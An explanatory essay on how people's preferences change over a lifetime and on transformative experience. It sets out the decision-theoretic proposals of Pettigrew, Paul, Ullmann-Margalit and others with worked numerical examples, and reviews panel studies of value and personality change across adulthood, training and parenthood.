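# Preference Change over a Lifetime and Transformative Experience

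## What it means for a person's preferences to change

A person's preferences change when they come to rank things differently. Ageing, parenthood, religious conversion, illness, work and study all cause such changes. Philosophers and economists study them because they raise a problem for the usual theory of rational choice, under which people should act on their preferences. If someone expects to want something else by the time the results of a choice arrive, it is unclear which preferences they should act on. The problem is sharpest in what philosophers call transformative experiences, from which a person learns something they could not have learned otherwise, and which also change what they care about.

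The decision whether to become a parent is the standard example. When Richard Pettigrew wrote *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018), he had struggled for over a decade with whether to adopt a child. His present values count against adopting, because a child would leave him less time for his friends and for the things he likes to do outside work. But some of his friends who became parents like their old friends as much as ever and yet now rank time with their child higher. He thinks it possible, perhaps likely, that adopting would change him in the same way, and that his new values would suit a parent's life better than his present ones do.

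Some changes in preference result partly from a person's own choices. Pettigrew imagines Aneri, who is deciding whether to become a police officer or a conservation officer, and who expects police training to make her value conformity more than she does now. Unchosen events, such as a terminal diagnosis, can also change a person's values. Other changes have no obvious trigger. Another of Pettigrew's characters, Blandine, wanted for years to play in a band, then lost that desire and now wants to study particle physics.

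A *preference* is a person's ranking of one outcome above another at a given time. A *self at a time* is the person as they are at one moment, with the beliefs and preferences they hold then. The term doesn't imply that the thirty-year-old and the sixty-year-old are literally two people. Any definition of "what this person wants" has a *time index*, which is the moment or moments whose preferences the definition uses. What Pettigrew wants may be one thing if the index is the day he decides whether to become a parent, and the opposite if it is a day ten years into parenthood.

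### Expected utility, and whose utility

Decision theory turns familiar advice (think about how good each outcome would be and how likely it is) into arithmetic. A *utility function* assigns numbers to outcomes so that a person's choices maximise the expected number. To find the *expected utility* of an act, the person multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by the probability they give it, on the supposition that they perform the act, and adds up the products:

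V(a) = Σ P(s, supposing a) × U(a and s)

Here a is the act, s runs over the ways the world might turn out, P is the person's degree of belief and U is the utility function. According to the theory, the person should choose an act with the highest V. This works well for deciding whether to take an umbrella on a walk, because in half an hour the walker will feel much the same about getting wet as they do now.

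Adoption is different. The numbers below are only illustrative, but the two possible outcomes of an adoption come from an Oxford University Press blog post about the same problem.

| Outcome | Probability | Utility by present values | Utility by a parent's values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopts, and the family is happy | 0.8 if he adopts | 6 | 10 |
| Adopts, does not bond with the child, resents the loss of freedom | 0.2 if he adopts | 0 | 5 |
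| Stays child-free | 1 if he does not adopt | 5 | 3 |

By his present values, adopting has an expected utility of 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 0 = 4.8, slightly less than the 5 he gives to staying child-free. By a parent's values, adopting has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9, against 3 for staying child-free. The most interesting change is in the middle row. A parent who regrets much about the life may still prefer it to having no child, even though it looked like the worst outcome beforehand.

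Each column gives a definite recommendation, but expected utility theory has no rule for which column to use. It takes one utility function and one set of probabilities as inputs and works out what follows. Taking the utility function as given is reasonable as long as a person has only one for the period that matters.

Comparing the two columns requires a common scale, which the theory does not provide, so the fact that 9 is greater than 5 does not show that he should adopt. Utilities have no natural zero or unit. Pettigrew compares them to temperatures, which can be recorded equally well in Celsius or Fahrenheit. If we multiply every entry in the present-values column by ten, adopting scores 48 and staying child-free scores 50. Staying child-free still ranks higher within that column, but 50 is now greater than 9, so comparing across the columns would favor staying child-free instead of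 adopting.

The philosopher Sarah Moss objected to Pettigrew that a person's present utilities already cover everything they value now, including how much weight they want to give to the values they will hold later, so there is only ever one utility function to use. This is right if utilities just summarise a person's overall preferences. Pettigrew instead treats utilities as a measure of what people actually value, from which they then work out what to prefer. He separates *local* utilities, which belong to a person's self at a particular time, from the *decision-making* utilities a person should use when choosing, and asks how the decision-making ones should depend on the local ones. Even someone who agrees with Moss should find this a fair question, because a person can summarise their all-things-considered preferences only after deciding how much their later values count.

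### Two kinds of transformation

The extra column is one difficulty, and in some decisions the person also cannot fill it in. The philosopher L. A. Paul combined the two difficulties in *Becoming a Vampire*, the opening chapter of her book *Transformative Experience* (2014). She imagines someone with a single chance to become a vampire. All of this person's friends have already become vampires and love it, but none of them can explain what it is like.

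A person who has an *epistemically transformative experience* learns what it is like, which they could not have learned in any other way. Paul's example of an experience that is transformative only in this way is tasting durian, a pungent Southeast Asian fruit. Some people compare it to eating vanilla ice cream by a sewer, and others call it the king of fruits, but someone who hasn't tried it can't learn from either description how it will taste to them. If they order it for breakfast, they find out, and the rest of their day is unaffected.

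A *personally transformative experience* changes a person's core preferences or sense of self. It need not be a new kind of experience. Pettigrew's character Giang fits this description, though Pettigrew introduces him for another purpose. Giang values seriousness in everything. He knows that he could join in his friends' joking and even enjoy it, and he is fairly sure that if he spends more time with his friend Gail, he will come to care less about seriousness. He already knows what the company and the jokes are like, so the change would be in how he ranks them.

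A *transformative experience* in the strict sense both teaches a person something they could not have known beforehand and changes what they care about. Paul's main real-life example is having a first child. On her view, nobody can know beforehand what the attachment to their own child will be like, and that attachment reorders what the parent cares about. She says much the same of a person deaf from birth who has built a life in the Deaf community and is considering a cochlear implant. In *Précis of “Transformative Experience”*, Paul (2019) says that what the experience teaches the person causes them to change in some deep way. She adds that, strictly speaking, they remain the same person.

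Whether an experience is transformative in Paul's sense depends on the person. Someone who brought up a much younger brother may already know most of what a first-time parent learns. If so, having a child would not be transformative for them, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* notes.

In the table, epistemic transformation leaves cells blank and personal transformation adds a column. Paul holds that a choice with both features cannot be rational in the ordinary way if the person wants to make it by considering what the new life would be like for them. But one problem can arise without the other. Marcus Arvan's entry in the International Encyclopedia of Ethics (2020) reports an argument by R. A. Briggs that a change in preferences is enough to cause problems for decision theory, even if nothing transformative caused it. That seems correct. Blandine knows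 both that she used to want to be a musician and what wanting it was like, and she can still ask whether the old wish should count for anything.

### Big decisions

The epistemic half of Paul's account goes back to David Lewis's 1988 paper "What Experience Teaches" and to a thought experiment by Frank Jackson from the same decade. Jackson imagines Mary, who has learned everything books can teach her about colour while living in a black-and-white room. When she comes out and sees something red, she seems to learn what red looks like.

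The half about changing preferences owes most to Edna Ullmann-Margalit. Ullmann-Margalit (2006), in *Big Decisions*, compares decision theory to Newtonian physics, which holds for middle-sized objects and fails for the very small and the very large. An earlier version of the essay, from the mid-1980s, sets the idea out at length. In a very small decision, such as taking one of several identical sweets from a bowl, a person has no reason to favour any of them and simply picks. For the very large ones Ullmann-Margalit, in *Opting*, uses the verb "opt", and she gives such decisions four features:

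- The choice is likely to transform the person's beliefs and utilities, fairly abruptly.
- There is no way back, or none at a bearable cost.
- The person knows both of these things and believes that they have a genuine choice.
- The option they turn down keeps a "shadow presence", and they go on measuring their life against it.

Converts and drifters differ from people who knowingly make a big decision. A convert typically feels compelled and sees no alternative. A drifter knows they are making decisions but does not notice that any of them is big.

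Her diagnosis relies on what she calls the rationality base, the beliefs and desires by which anyone can judge what it is rational for a person to do. Opting replaces one base with another. She grants that decision theory can handle a person who learns something, revises a few probabilities and calculates the rest. But the change she has in mind is in how a person comes to assign values in the first place, and she thinks the chooser cannot work out the new way of valuing from the old one or know what it will feel like.

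That last claim is stronger than some of her own material supports. In a footnote to *Big Decisions*, she describes a man who hesitated to have children because his friends had all become boring once they had them. He had a child, became boring in just the way he had predicted, and was happy. So his difficulty was not ignorance, at least about becoming boring. His earlier self disapproved of the change and his later self approved, and it is hard to say whether he decided well. Ullmann-Margalit leaves this open, asking, "Who is asking? Who is answering, and on whose behalf?"

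Ullmann-Margalit thinks that people can perhaps opt reasonably even if they cannot opt rationally, in the sense of choosing what is best. She advises breaking a big step into smaller, reversible ones where possible. A woman unsure about marrying a man can live with him for a while first. An academic with an offer from a country they have never visited can teach there for a term, then bring the family for a year, and by then the final decision may seem ordinary. She admits that this is not always possible, and childbirth is an obvious exception.

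The advice has another limit. Small steps keep a person's circumstances reversible, but they may not do the same for the person's preferences. The academic can return to the old job after a year abroad and find that they no longer want it, because they now judge the trial with preferences that the year itself may have changed. A series of such trials, each harmless on its own, could amount to drifting in her sense, even if the person believes they are choosing carefully. The advice is still good, since it lets people learn things they could not otherwise know and keeps more options available, but it does not settle whether their earlier or later preferences should decide.

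### Who has to answer

A person choosing for themselves has some advantages. They know their present preferences directly, they will live with most of the consequences, and they answer mainly to themselves if they give their later wishes too little weight.

Someone choosing for another person may not be able to rely on that person's current preferences. Parents who consider a cochlear implant for a deaf infant are choosing between futures in which the child will probably care about different things, and the infant has no settled preferences to consult. A daughter who speaks for a father with advanced dementia, by contrast, has decades of evidence about what he used to want but may find it hard to tell what he wants today.

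A designer who defines a utility function for a machine meant to serve someone has to decide in advance the time at which that person's preferences count, often for people the designer will never meet. Leaving the time unspecified still amounts to a choice. If the machine learns a user's preferences from last year's behaviour and then stops learning, it will keep serving last year's preferences. The designer also has to consider that the machine may change what its user wants while helping, as a spouse or an employer can.

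The task has the same order for each of them, because the later steps rely on the earlier ones:

1. Sort the change: find out whether the person has come to value something different or has only learned new facts.
2. Forecast how their values are likely to change, and how far anyone can trust the forecast.
3. Put a value on outcomes that the person cannot fully know beforehand.
4. Choose the time index: past, present or future preferences, or some combination of them.
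5. Ask how the change came about and whether the person approves of it.
6. For the designer, write the result into the machine's objective.

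## Telling changed values from changed beliefs

Someone offered a choice of two lottery tickets usually doesn't care which one they get. If they learn that the left ticket has won, they prefer it. The philosophers Strohmaier and Messerli, in *Preference Change* (2023), use this case to show that a preference can change while the person's values stay the same. The person always wanted a winning ticket and has now learned which one it is. In a *fundamental preference change*, a person comes to value something different for its own sake, and no new fact explains the shift.

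A change in values and a change in beliefs can look the same from outside. In another of their examples, an applicant assigns a utility of 20 to getting a university place, −10 to being rejected and 0 to not applying, and puts the chance of success at 40%. Applying has an expected utility of 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × (−10) = 2, so the applicant should apply. Suppose they decide not to. They may have heard that their chance is only 20%, which lowers the expected utility to −4. Or they may have lost some interest in university, so that a place is worth 10 instead of 20, which lowers it to −2. A parent who sees only that they haven't applied can't tell which happened.

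### A test, and two ways it fails

The obvious test is whether the earlier self would have made the later self's choice if they had known the new facts. If a prospective applicant decides not to apply after learning the odds of admission, only their beliefs have changed, because they would have made the same decision a month ago if they had known the odds. If they have lost interest, their values have changed, because no fact about admissions would have put off their earlier self. The test covers only the facts the person actually learned, so it is more modest than asking what they would want if they knew everything.

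If only a person's beliefs have changed, their earlier and later selves want the same things, so it hardly matters which self's preferences guide a decision. The person can use whichever beliefs are better informed. If their values have changed, more facts will not settle which self's preferences should count.

The test can give the wrong answer when news changes a person without giving them a reason to change. Strohmaier and Messerli describe an outgoing person who receives a letter about the death of a loved one and stops liking social events. The letter would have had the same effect a year earlier, so the test counts this as a change of belief. But the person may not have liked parties as a means to something that the death took away. For Strohmaier and Messerli, a change caused by information counts as a change of belief only if the information works through something the person already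 wanted, as the winning number does for someone who wants to win.

The test also fails for experiences that teach and change a person at once, because nobody can tell the earlier self everything the later self knows. A couple can tell a childless friend about the broken nights and the cost of childcare, but if Paul is right they cannot convey what it is like to be attached to their own child. Pettigrew notes that many new parents say holding their baby taught them the importance of family. They may have discovered something about what they already cared about, or they may have gained a new value that feels like a discovery. Telling the earlier self everything that can be told is still useful, since it shows how much of the difference ordinary information accounts for. The rest could be a difference in either knowledge or values.

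Some philosophers doubt that there are any fundamental preferences to change. Richard Bradley points out that even a preference for chocolate over strawberry ice cream depends on beliefs. Strohmaier and Messerli reply that a preference is fundamental if the person doesn't hold it because of some further preference, even if new information could change it. They argue that such preferences must exist because a finite mind can't store an endless chain of reasons, and a chain that loops back on itself justifies nothing. For example, someone who prefers a career in philosophy to one in finance because they prefer thought to money can't then justify preferring thought to money by citing their career preference.

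People differ in what they value for its own sake. Two believers may behave alike for years, though one wants to do good because God commands it and the other obeys God because they think God commands what is good. If both lost their faith, only the first would lose their reason for doing good.

### Constant tastes

Economists have long tried to explain changes in people's choices without assuming that their fundamental tastes change. In the best-known attempt, the 1977 paper *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* ("there is no disputing about tastes"), George Stigler and Gary Becker propose that tastes are stable and the same for everyone, and that people care about underlying goods which they produce from the things they buy. On this view, a person's utility is U(f(x, c)), where x is what they buy or do, c is their circumstances, and f gives the amount of the underlying good that results. U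 never changes, so if someone's choices change, it is because c has changed and x now produces a different amount of what they always wanted.

Stigler and Becker suppose that heroin users want euphoria, and that the more of it they have had, the more heroin they need to produce the same amount. If addicts still want almost as much euphoria as before, they will use more and more heroin without any change in their tastes. On a similar account of fashion, people who wore shoulder pads in the 1980s and wouldn't wear them now have always wanted social distinction, which clothes provide only while they are new in the right way.

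This explanation works well for fashion. It is less convincing for heroin, which acts on the nervous system. If preferences are states of that system, we should expect the drug to alter some of them. Strohmaier and Messerli make the same point about pregnancy and growing up.

Stigler and Becker also claimed that no rival approach was as general or as powerful. But a model in which preferences may change normally includes the stable model as a special case, so their advantage can only be simplicity. Their approach also needs assumptions about euphoria and the demand for it, and Bradley thinks such assumptions may be as ad hoc as the changes of taste they replace. The philosophers Franz Dietrich and Christian List add that redescribing every change of taste as learning requires crediting people with beliefs and preferences about far more things than they plausibly have in mind. A clever enough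 modeller can often find a constant utility function that fits a person's choices, so finding one is weak evidence that the person's values stayed the same.

Pettigrew considers whether the same idea could guide someone making a choice, and calls it the Unchanging Utility Solution. His character Erik can pay an extra £50 into his pension scheme this month and get in return a free trip to a white-knuckle theme park when he is ninety, if he lives that long. Erik would love the trip now but probably won't enjoy it at ninety.

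If Erik treats "a trip to the theme park" as one outcome with one utility, he may buy something that he won't enjoy. He should instead treat a trip now and a trip at ninety as different outcomes. Suppose, for illustration, that he values bodily pleasure throughout his life, and that a trip now would give him 10 units of it, a trip at ninety −2, and spending the £50 on something else 1. If he buys the £50 ticket for a trip at ninety, he ends up 1 unit worse off if he leaves it unused and 3 units worse off if he goes. He should decline the offer, and his present love of rollercoasters is no reason to accept it.

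Pettigrew agrees with this verdict and compares it to a joke of his brother's. His brother hated broccoli and refused to learn to like it, because then he would end up eating it. The joke depends on his using his current tastes to judge eating broccoli in a future where he would like it.

It is harder to find something constant in other cases. Aneri, who expects police training to make her value conformity more, isn't choosing between two sources of bodily pleasure. Pettigrew thinks the most natural candidate is that she always values getting what she prefers at the time. To find the utility of a whole life, we then take each moment, ask how well it satisfies the preferences she has at that moment, and (in the simplest version) add up the results:

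U(life) = Σ u_t(what happens at t)

Here u_t measures her preferences at time t. They can change by any amount from one time to another, while the rule for adding the u_t stays fixed.

For Erik, this version usually gives the same answer, since at ninety he would presumably rather stay at home. The two versions can give different answers if age changes his opinions more than his body. If the old Erik would still enjoy the ride but has come to think thrill-seeking is silly, the trip would give him pleasure but frustrate his preferences. It could then be worth buying if he values pleasure throughout his life, but not if he values getting what he prefers. A constant utility function therefore gives clear advice only once we know what the person values throughout life.

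One of Pettigrew's two objections to the preference version concerns Chinara, who wants very much to have written a novel but has little interest in writing one. She also knows that writers tend to stop caring about having written a novel once they have finished. If that happens to her, she will never have what she wants while she wants it, so the sum gives her no reason to write. Yet it seems reasonable to work towards something one cares about. The sum could instead include how much she values her whole life at each moment, and then her years of wanting the book would count. But then we would be accepting that her values change, and combining them.

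The other objection is that the preference version makes it too easy to abandon one's values. Police work would suit Aneri's later values very slightly better than conservation work suits her present ones, so the sum favours joining the police, however much she would have to change. It would also favour training that led someone to delight in what they now find contemptible, if it left them slightly better satisfied. It is hard to see what a person who always chose this way would value at all. This objection seems decisive against the preference version as a general rule, but it does not undermine the advice about Erik, whose enjoyment of rollercoasters is probably not something he would defend as a value.

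### Preferences about preferences

People also have preferences about what to prefer. Someone who enjoys reality television may wish they enjoyed Handel. If these higher-order preferences stay the same while the ordinary ones change, a person could use them to decide which ordinary ones to act on. Pettigrew calls this the Utility of Utility Solution, and finds something close to it in Ullmann-Margalit's work. In one version, the person scores each option by every set of preferences they might have, weights each score by how much they would like to have those preferences, and adds the weighted scores.

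Weighting both present and desired preferences works well for Giang, who values only seriousness but would like to care about it a little less. Suppose an evening of serious reading scores 10 by his present preferences and an evening of jokes with his friend Gail scores 2, while by the preferences he would like to have, reading scores 5 and joking 9. If he gives his present preferences a weight of 0.2 and the others 0.8, reading scores 6 and joking 7.6, so he should see Gail.

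The method is much less helpful for Erik. If he has no view about which tastes he should have at ninety, he cannot apply it. If he hopes to be a thrill-seeker all his life, it favours buying the ticket, even if he is sure that he will stop being one and hate the ride.

Higher-order preferences can also change. A person who is happy to prefer a child-free life may become a parent who is happy to prefer parenthood, and the choice between earlier and later preferences then arises for the higher-order preferences too. Appealing to a third level raises the same question. Pettigrew also denies that higher-order preferences deserve priority. Someone who believes that it is below 15°C and disbelieves that it is below 30°C must give up one of the two attitudes, but the conflict doesn't determine which. Similarly, a person who loves reality television and wishes they didn't could change their viewing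 habits or give up the snobbery behind the wish.

### One correct utility function

Another way to explain change away is to treat a person's values as beliefs about what is valuable. Suppose that there is one objectively correct utility function and that nobody is certain what it is. A person's own utilities are then their best estimate of it. Pettigrew, who calls this the One True Utility Solution, writes the estimate as an expectation:

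U(a and s) = Σ P(OU is correct) × OU(a and s)

The sum runs over every utility function OU that might be correct, and P is the person's degree of belief in each. When Blandine gives up music for physics, she has become less confident that a musician's life is very valuable and more confident that a physicist's is.

This would turn the puzzle about values into a puzzle about beliefs, where people seldom worry about which moment counts. One explanation is the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's *reflection principle*. It requires a person's present degree of belief to equal the average of the degrees they might have later, weighted by how likely each is. Someone who is sure that tomorrow they will be 70% confident of rain on Saturday should be 70% confident now. If they think they are equally likely to end up at 60% or 70%, they should be at 65% now.

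Pettigrew applies the principle to Effie, who is twenty and is considering joining the army. She gives equal credence to two utility functions. Both assign 5 to civilian life, but one assigns 9 to a soldier's life and the other assigns 1. Enlisting is therefore worth 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 1 = 5 to her, the same as civilian life. She expects to be 90% confident in one of the two functions by thirty, but she can't tell which. Enlisting will then be worth either 8.2 or 1.8 to her, which average 5, so it makes no difference whether she uses her present evaluation or the average of her future ones.

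Pettigrew proves that this holds generally for people who satisfy the reflection principle, provided they treat the correct utility function as independent of how the world turns out. If Effie can put off the decision without losing anything, she should, because at thirty she would enlist in the first case and stay out in the second, for an average utility of 0.5 × 8.2 + 0.5 × 5 = 6.6. When a change of values is a form of learning, the value of waiting for it can be calculated with ordinary decision theory.

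But future beliefs are not always better than present ones. Someone who has just eaten magic mushrooms may know that in ten minutes they will be confident that they are floating in outer space, but that is no reason to believe it now. Under a weaker principle, people should defer only to future beliefs that are rational and that they will reach by a rational process. Pettigrew tests this principle on Fernando, who can make a binding promise to give a tenth of his pension to charity but expects that once he retires he will prefer to give the money to his children. If Fernando thinks this change will be irrational, he can ignore it and make the promise. The retired Fernando might think his younger self was irrational, though, so much depends on whose judgment counts.

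Fernando's partner Franklin is a counterexample even to the weaker principle. He now ranks health charities above educational ones, expects to reverse the order by retirement, and thinks both rankings and the shift between them are rational. His later self will not know anything that he doesn't, so he has no duty to adopt its ranking.

Pettigrew concludes that a person should treat their future opinions as they would treat another person's, as evidence whose strength depends on its track record. He borrows an example from Michael Titelbaum and Matthew Kopec in which ten people judge a series of claims. On each claim, nine of them agree and are right, and one is wrong, but who is wrong varies unpredictably. One of the ten who judges a claim true should be 90% confident in it. If a randomly chosen companion disagrees, that confidence should fall to 50%, and if the companion agrees, it should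 rise to 100%. The same reasoning applies if the companions are one's own future selves. After taking their opinions into account, a person can act on their present beliefs without wronging anyone, because all of their selves are trying to find out the same truth.

This helps with values only if there is a truth about them to find. Most people would accept that the destruction of the world is worse than a scratched finger, but the One True Utility Solution also requires a fact about whether physics is better than playing in a band, and by how much. Pettigrew finds that implausible, and if he is right, the comparison with beliefs fails. In that case, someone who consults their other selves about values but then acts only on their present values has not given the other selves' values the weight they deserve. The idea can still be right about particular changes. Someone who stops enjoying cruel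 jokes may have learned something, even if someone who moves from health charities to educational ones has not.

### Models that let values change

In Dietrich and List's model, a person's reasons for preferring an option are those of its properties that motivate them at the time. A *weighing relation* ranks sets of properties, and the person ranks options by the motivating properties each one has. Strohmaier and Messerli illustrate the model with Paris, a student choosing a degree. Medicine has a great professor, physics has a lot of mathematics, and biology has neither. Paris's weighing relation ranks both properties together first, then the professor alone, then mathematics alone, then neither.

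| What motivates Paris | Her ranking of the degrees |
|---|---|
| The professor and the mathematics | Medicine, then physics, then biology |
| Only the professor | Medicine, then physics and biology equally |
| Only the mathematics | Physics, then medicine and biology equally |
| Neither | All three equally |

Paris can move from one row to another without learning anything, since she knew all along that physics has more mathematics. The model therefore covers changes that no new fact explains. But the weighing relation never changes. If mathematics always counted against a course for Paris, no shift in her attention could lead her to prefer physics to medicine, though people do sometimes come to love a subject they hated. Strohmaier and Messerli also argue that the weighing relation is itself a kind of preference, so the changes in the table are not truly fundamental. On that reading, Dietrich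 and List's account is somewhat like Stigler and Becker's, except that it explains change by what motivates a person rather than by her circumstances.

Sven Ove Hansson and Till Grüne-Yanoff take a change in preference as given and work out which other preferences must change with it. If Lane prefers Bowie to Britney Spears and Britney to the Bee Gees, and then comes to prefer the Bee Gees to Bowie, she must revise at least one other ranking to stay consistent. They advise changing as little as possible. But because their model starts from a change that has already happened, it can't explain why an experience changes one person's preferences but not another's.

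Strohmaier and Messerli propose a model to fill that gap. In one example, Doyle and Paris both prefer medicine to physics, enrol in medicine, and see a patient die. Doyle then switches to physics, while Paris stays. The example assumes that neither has learned anything relevant and that both wanted medicine equally strongly. They differ in their *commitment*, which is how hard a preference is to change. Commitment is distinct from strength. A fickle lover wants someone desperately on Monday and someone else on Wednesday, while most people only slightly prefer $1,010 to $1,000 but might need a religious conversion to reverse that preference.

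In the model, an experience has an intensity and a new preference that it pushes the person towards. Two rules follow:

- If the person changes, they adopt the consistent ranking that includes the new preference and gives up the least total commitment.
- They change only if the intensity of the experience is greater than that total.

Suppose that the patient's death pushes both students towards preferring physics to medicine with an intensity of 7, and that the commitment to preferring medicine is 6 for Doyle and 8 for Paris. Only Doyle changes his preference, because the push is stronger than his commitment but weaker than Paris's. The first rule also limits how much Doyle's preferences change. Suppose he also has a commitment of 3 to preferring medicine to biology and one of 2 to preferring physics to biology. Putting physics first and biology last overrides only his commitment of 6, while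 moving biology to the top as well would override all three commitments, which total 11.

Strohmaier and Messerli offer this as a hypothesis, but it has a serious measurement problem. If the only evidence that an experience was intense enough is that the person changed, the second rule explains nothing. They suggest measuring intensity independently, by how pleasant or unpleasant the experience was. The hypothesis also requires intensity and commitment to be measured on the same scale, and intensity to be comparable between people.

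The model is more doubtful as an account of how people *should* change. Strohmaier and Messerli reasonably argue that a rational person shouldn't reconsider their degree because of a paper cut. But a quiet conversation can be a better reason to give up medicine than an overwhelming experience.

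## Forecasting how a person's values will change

Nobody can measure a student's commitment to medicine before the experience that tests it, so a forecaster usually has to start from how other people's values have changed. The best evidence comes from panel studies, in which researchers ask the same people the same questions repeatedly over many years. A useful forecast gives the likely direction and size of the change, and how much people vary around the average.

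Many of these studies use the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's scheme, which arranges ten broad values in a circle, with conflicting values on opposite sides. The *openness to change* values (stimulation and self-direction) are opposite the *conservation* values (security, conformity and tradition). Universalism (concern for everyone's welfare and for nature) and benevolence (concern for the people close to one) are opposite power and achievement. Hedonism lies between achievement and stimulation. Respondents rate how important each item is as a guiding principle in their lives. Researchers usually subtract each person's average rating from that person's ratings, so a score shows how much a value matters compared with the person's other values.

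These values are broader than the preferences that decide a particular choice. Someone can put security first without knowing which of two jobs they would take. But a change in someone's values is a reason to expect changes in many of their particular preferences.

### Growing older, or being born later

The easiest way to forecast is to compare people of different ages at one time. *Human Values Across the Lifespan* (2025) compares people aged 18 to 75. Older people gave more weight to conservation and less to openness to change, and hedonism declined continuously with age. These differences don't show that a twenty-year-old will care less about pleasure at sixty, because today's sixty-year-olds may have cared less about it all their lives.

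Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, followed 1,599 Dutch people who answered the same questions seven times between 2008 and 2020. At the start, the youngest generation (average age 21) scored 0.51 points higher on hedonism than the oldest (average age 68). Hedonism didn't change in any generation over the next twelve years, so at least in this panel, the gap came from when people were born. The gap in stimulation was larger, at 0.85 points, but the youngest generation's score then fell by about 0.55, so the older people's scores were a fair guide to how the younger people's would change.

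Even when a study follows the same people over time, researchers cannot separate the effects of ageing, generation and historical period without adding an assumption, because a person's age is always the survey year minus their birth year. Leijen and colleagues attributed most of the differences between age groups in a Dutch panel to generation. Smallenbroek and Stanciu (2024), in *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, analysed the same panel with a different model and attributed most of them to age. Both teams found a generational difference in hedonism.

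A forecaster can avoid part of this dispute by using the changes researchers saw in the same people over time. The table compares the two analyses.

| Value | People who answered all seven times (1,599) | All respondents aged 25 to 70 (10,860) |
|---|---|---|
| Universalism | Rises, most among the youngest | Rises at all ages, by about 0.2 standard deviations a decade |
| Stimulation | Falls in all but the oldest generation | Falls among younger adults, then levels off |
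| Hedonism | No change | Rises slightly, by about 0.08 standard deviations a decade |
| Self-direction | Rises in all but the oldest generation | No average change |
| Conformity | No change | Rises among younger adults, falls among older ones |

A standard deviation measures how widely people differ, and about two-thirds of people are within one standard deviation of the average. A rise of 0.2 standard deviations would take someone from the middle of the population to about the 58th percentile, which is noticeable in a survey but perhaps not in everyday life. Some of the disagreements in the table may come from differences between the teams' scales. Smallenbroek and Stanciu measured hedonism with a single item, "a comfortable life", and Leijen and colleagues added "pleasure". The two scales could give different results because people who become less interested in pleasure may still value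 comfort.

Both teams found the most change among younger adults. Leijen and colleagues also compared how each person ranked their values in 2008 and 2020, using a correlation that equals 1 if the order stayed the same. The median was 0.72 for the generation born between 1946 and 1964, and 0.51 for the youngest generation. A quarter of the youngest generation scored below 0.29. A forecast for a 21-year-old should therefore have a much wider range than one for a 54-year-old.

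That youngest group had only 106 people. The 1,599 people were just 24% of those who answered the values questions in 2008, and they were older and slightly better educated than the full panel. People whose lives changed most may have been more likely to drop out, in which case the results understate change.

Longer studies show that even a correct ten-year forecast can be misleading about later years. Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023), in *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, analysed data on 242 highly educated German peace activists and sympathisers from an average age of 28 to 46. Their openness to change fell during their thirties but returned to its starting level by their mid-forties. In a representative German sample, openness fell overall, so the recovery may be specific to the activists.

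The largest recent source on personality is *Personality traits are less stable than people think* (Wright, Krämer and colleagues, 2026). It combined eight panel studies from the United States, Germany, Australia and the Netherlands, with 166,971 people, and estimated average change in the "Big Five" traits between ages 15 and 90. Extraversion fell by 0.78 standard deviations, openness to experience by 0.54 and neuroticism by 0.40, while conscientiousness rose by 0.48 and agreeableness by 0.22. Spread over 75 years, these changes average about 0.01 standard deviations a year or less.

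### How much of the change lasts

Some people also change in the opposite direction from their group's average. Among the German activists, average conservation values rose from 4.67 to 5.16 on a scale from 0 to 8, or about 0.11 points every four years. But the standard deviation of individual trends was about 0.17 points per four years. If those trends follow a bell curve, roughly a quarter of the activists became less attached to conservation values, and a forecast based on the average trend would have got the direction of their change wrong.

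The data also contain a lot of temporary change. Smallenbroek and Stanciu found that about half of the variation in value scores was between different answers from the same person, but steady individual trends explained only 1 to 2% of the variation. Much of the remaining within-person variation probably came from moods, passing events, and people reading a question differently on a different day.

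Leijen and colleagues measured how well people kept their places relative to one another on each value. The average correlation between consecutive surveys, one to three years apart, was 0.53. If the shifts between surveys had all been permanent and unrelated to one another, these correlations would multiply, and after six intervals the correlation between 2008 and 2020 would be roughly 0.02. It was actually 0.44, so much of the movement between surveys must have been temporary or measurement error.

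If each answer combines a settled value with noise, and the settled value drifts at a constant rate, the two correlations imply that people's settled values in 2008 and 2020 were correlated at about 0.8. This is only a rough estimate, but it suggests that settled values are much more stable than questionnaire answers.

A forecaster should therefore be slow to conclude from one surprising answer that a person's values have changed. If a father who has always put his independence first says one winter that he now cares most about being looked after, his daughter can ask him again in spring. If he gives the same answer, she has much better evidence that his values have changed.

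### Work, children and faith

Most events philosophers discuss are more specific than ageing, such as the police training that Pettigrew's Aneri is considering. Anat Bardi and colleagues (2014) measured the values of police trainees in England before their training and nine months after. According to Smallenbroek and colleagues' summary, people who already held certain values strongly were more likely to develop them further than people who held opposing ones. If conformity already matters to Aneri and is part of why she wants to join, it will probably come to matter more to her, as she expects. If she is joining for the outdoor work and dislikes hierarchy, the average change among trainees is a poor basis for predicting hers.

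Professional training may also change personality. *Do students' personality traits change during medical training?* reports results for 244 students measured in their first and sixth years. Agreeableness rose by 0.72 standard deviations, over three times the rise that Wright and colleagues estimate between the ages of 15 and 90. Neuroticism fell by 0.29 and conscientiousness by 0.25. These differences alone can't show that the training caused the changes, because the students were also growing up. The results are still useful to someone about to start medical school, who will also be growing up during the training.

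Studies that measure people before and after they have a child find less change than parents' own stories might suggest. *Stability and change in major life goals during the transition to parenthood*, by Caroline Wehner and colleagues, compared 248 parents with 294 people who had partners but no children, at two points in time. Becoming a parent led to little average change in how important people considered achievement, power, variety, affiliation, altruism and intimacy. But women without children tended to care more about achievement and variety than mothers did, and PsyPost's *Mothers are less likely to endorse status related life goals* reports that future mothers cared less about status before their first child was born.

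A forecaster who compared parents with non-parents only after the parents had children could mistake a difference that already existed for an effect of parenthood. Someone watching their friends could make the same mistake. Pettigrew's friends who became parents now put time with their children first, but friends who chose to have children may have been more inclined towards that priority from the start.

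More specific attitudes do seem to change. *Attitudes to work and parenthood* uses three surveys of the same young Swedish adults and found that changes in family life shifted their attitudes to parenthood and to work in opposite directions. These findings are compatible with Wehner's, because a parent could care as much about intimacy as before but now find it mainly in their child, and a survey of broad life goals would not show that. This may be the change that matters to someone deciding whether to adopt. The small average changes in life goals therefore do not refute Paul's claim that parenthood can transform a person, but they are a reason to doubt that it usually transforms everything.

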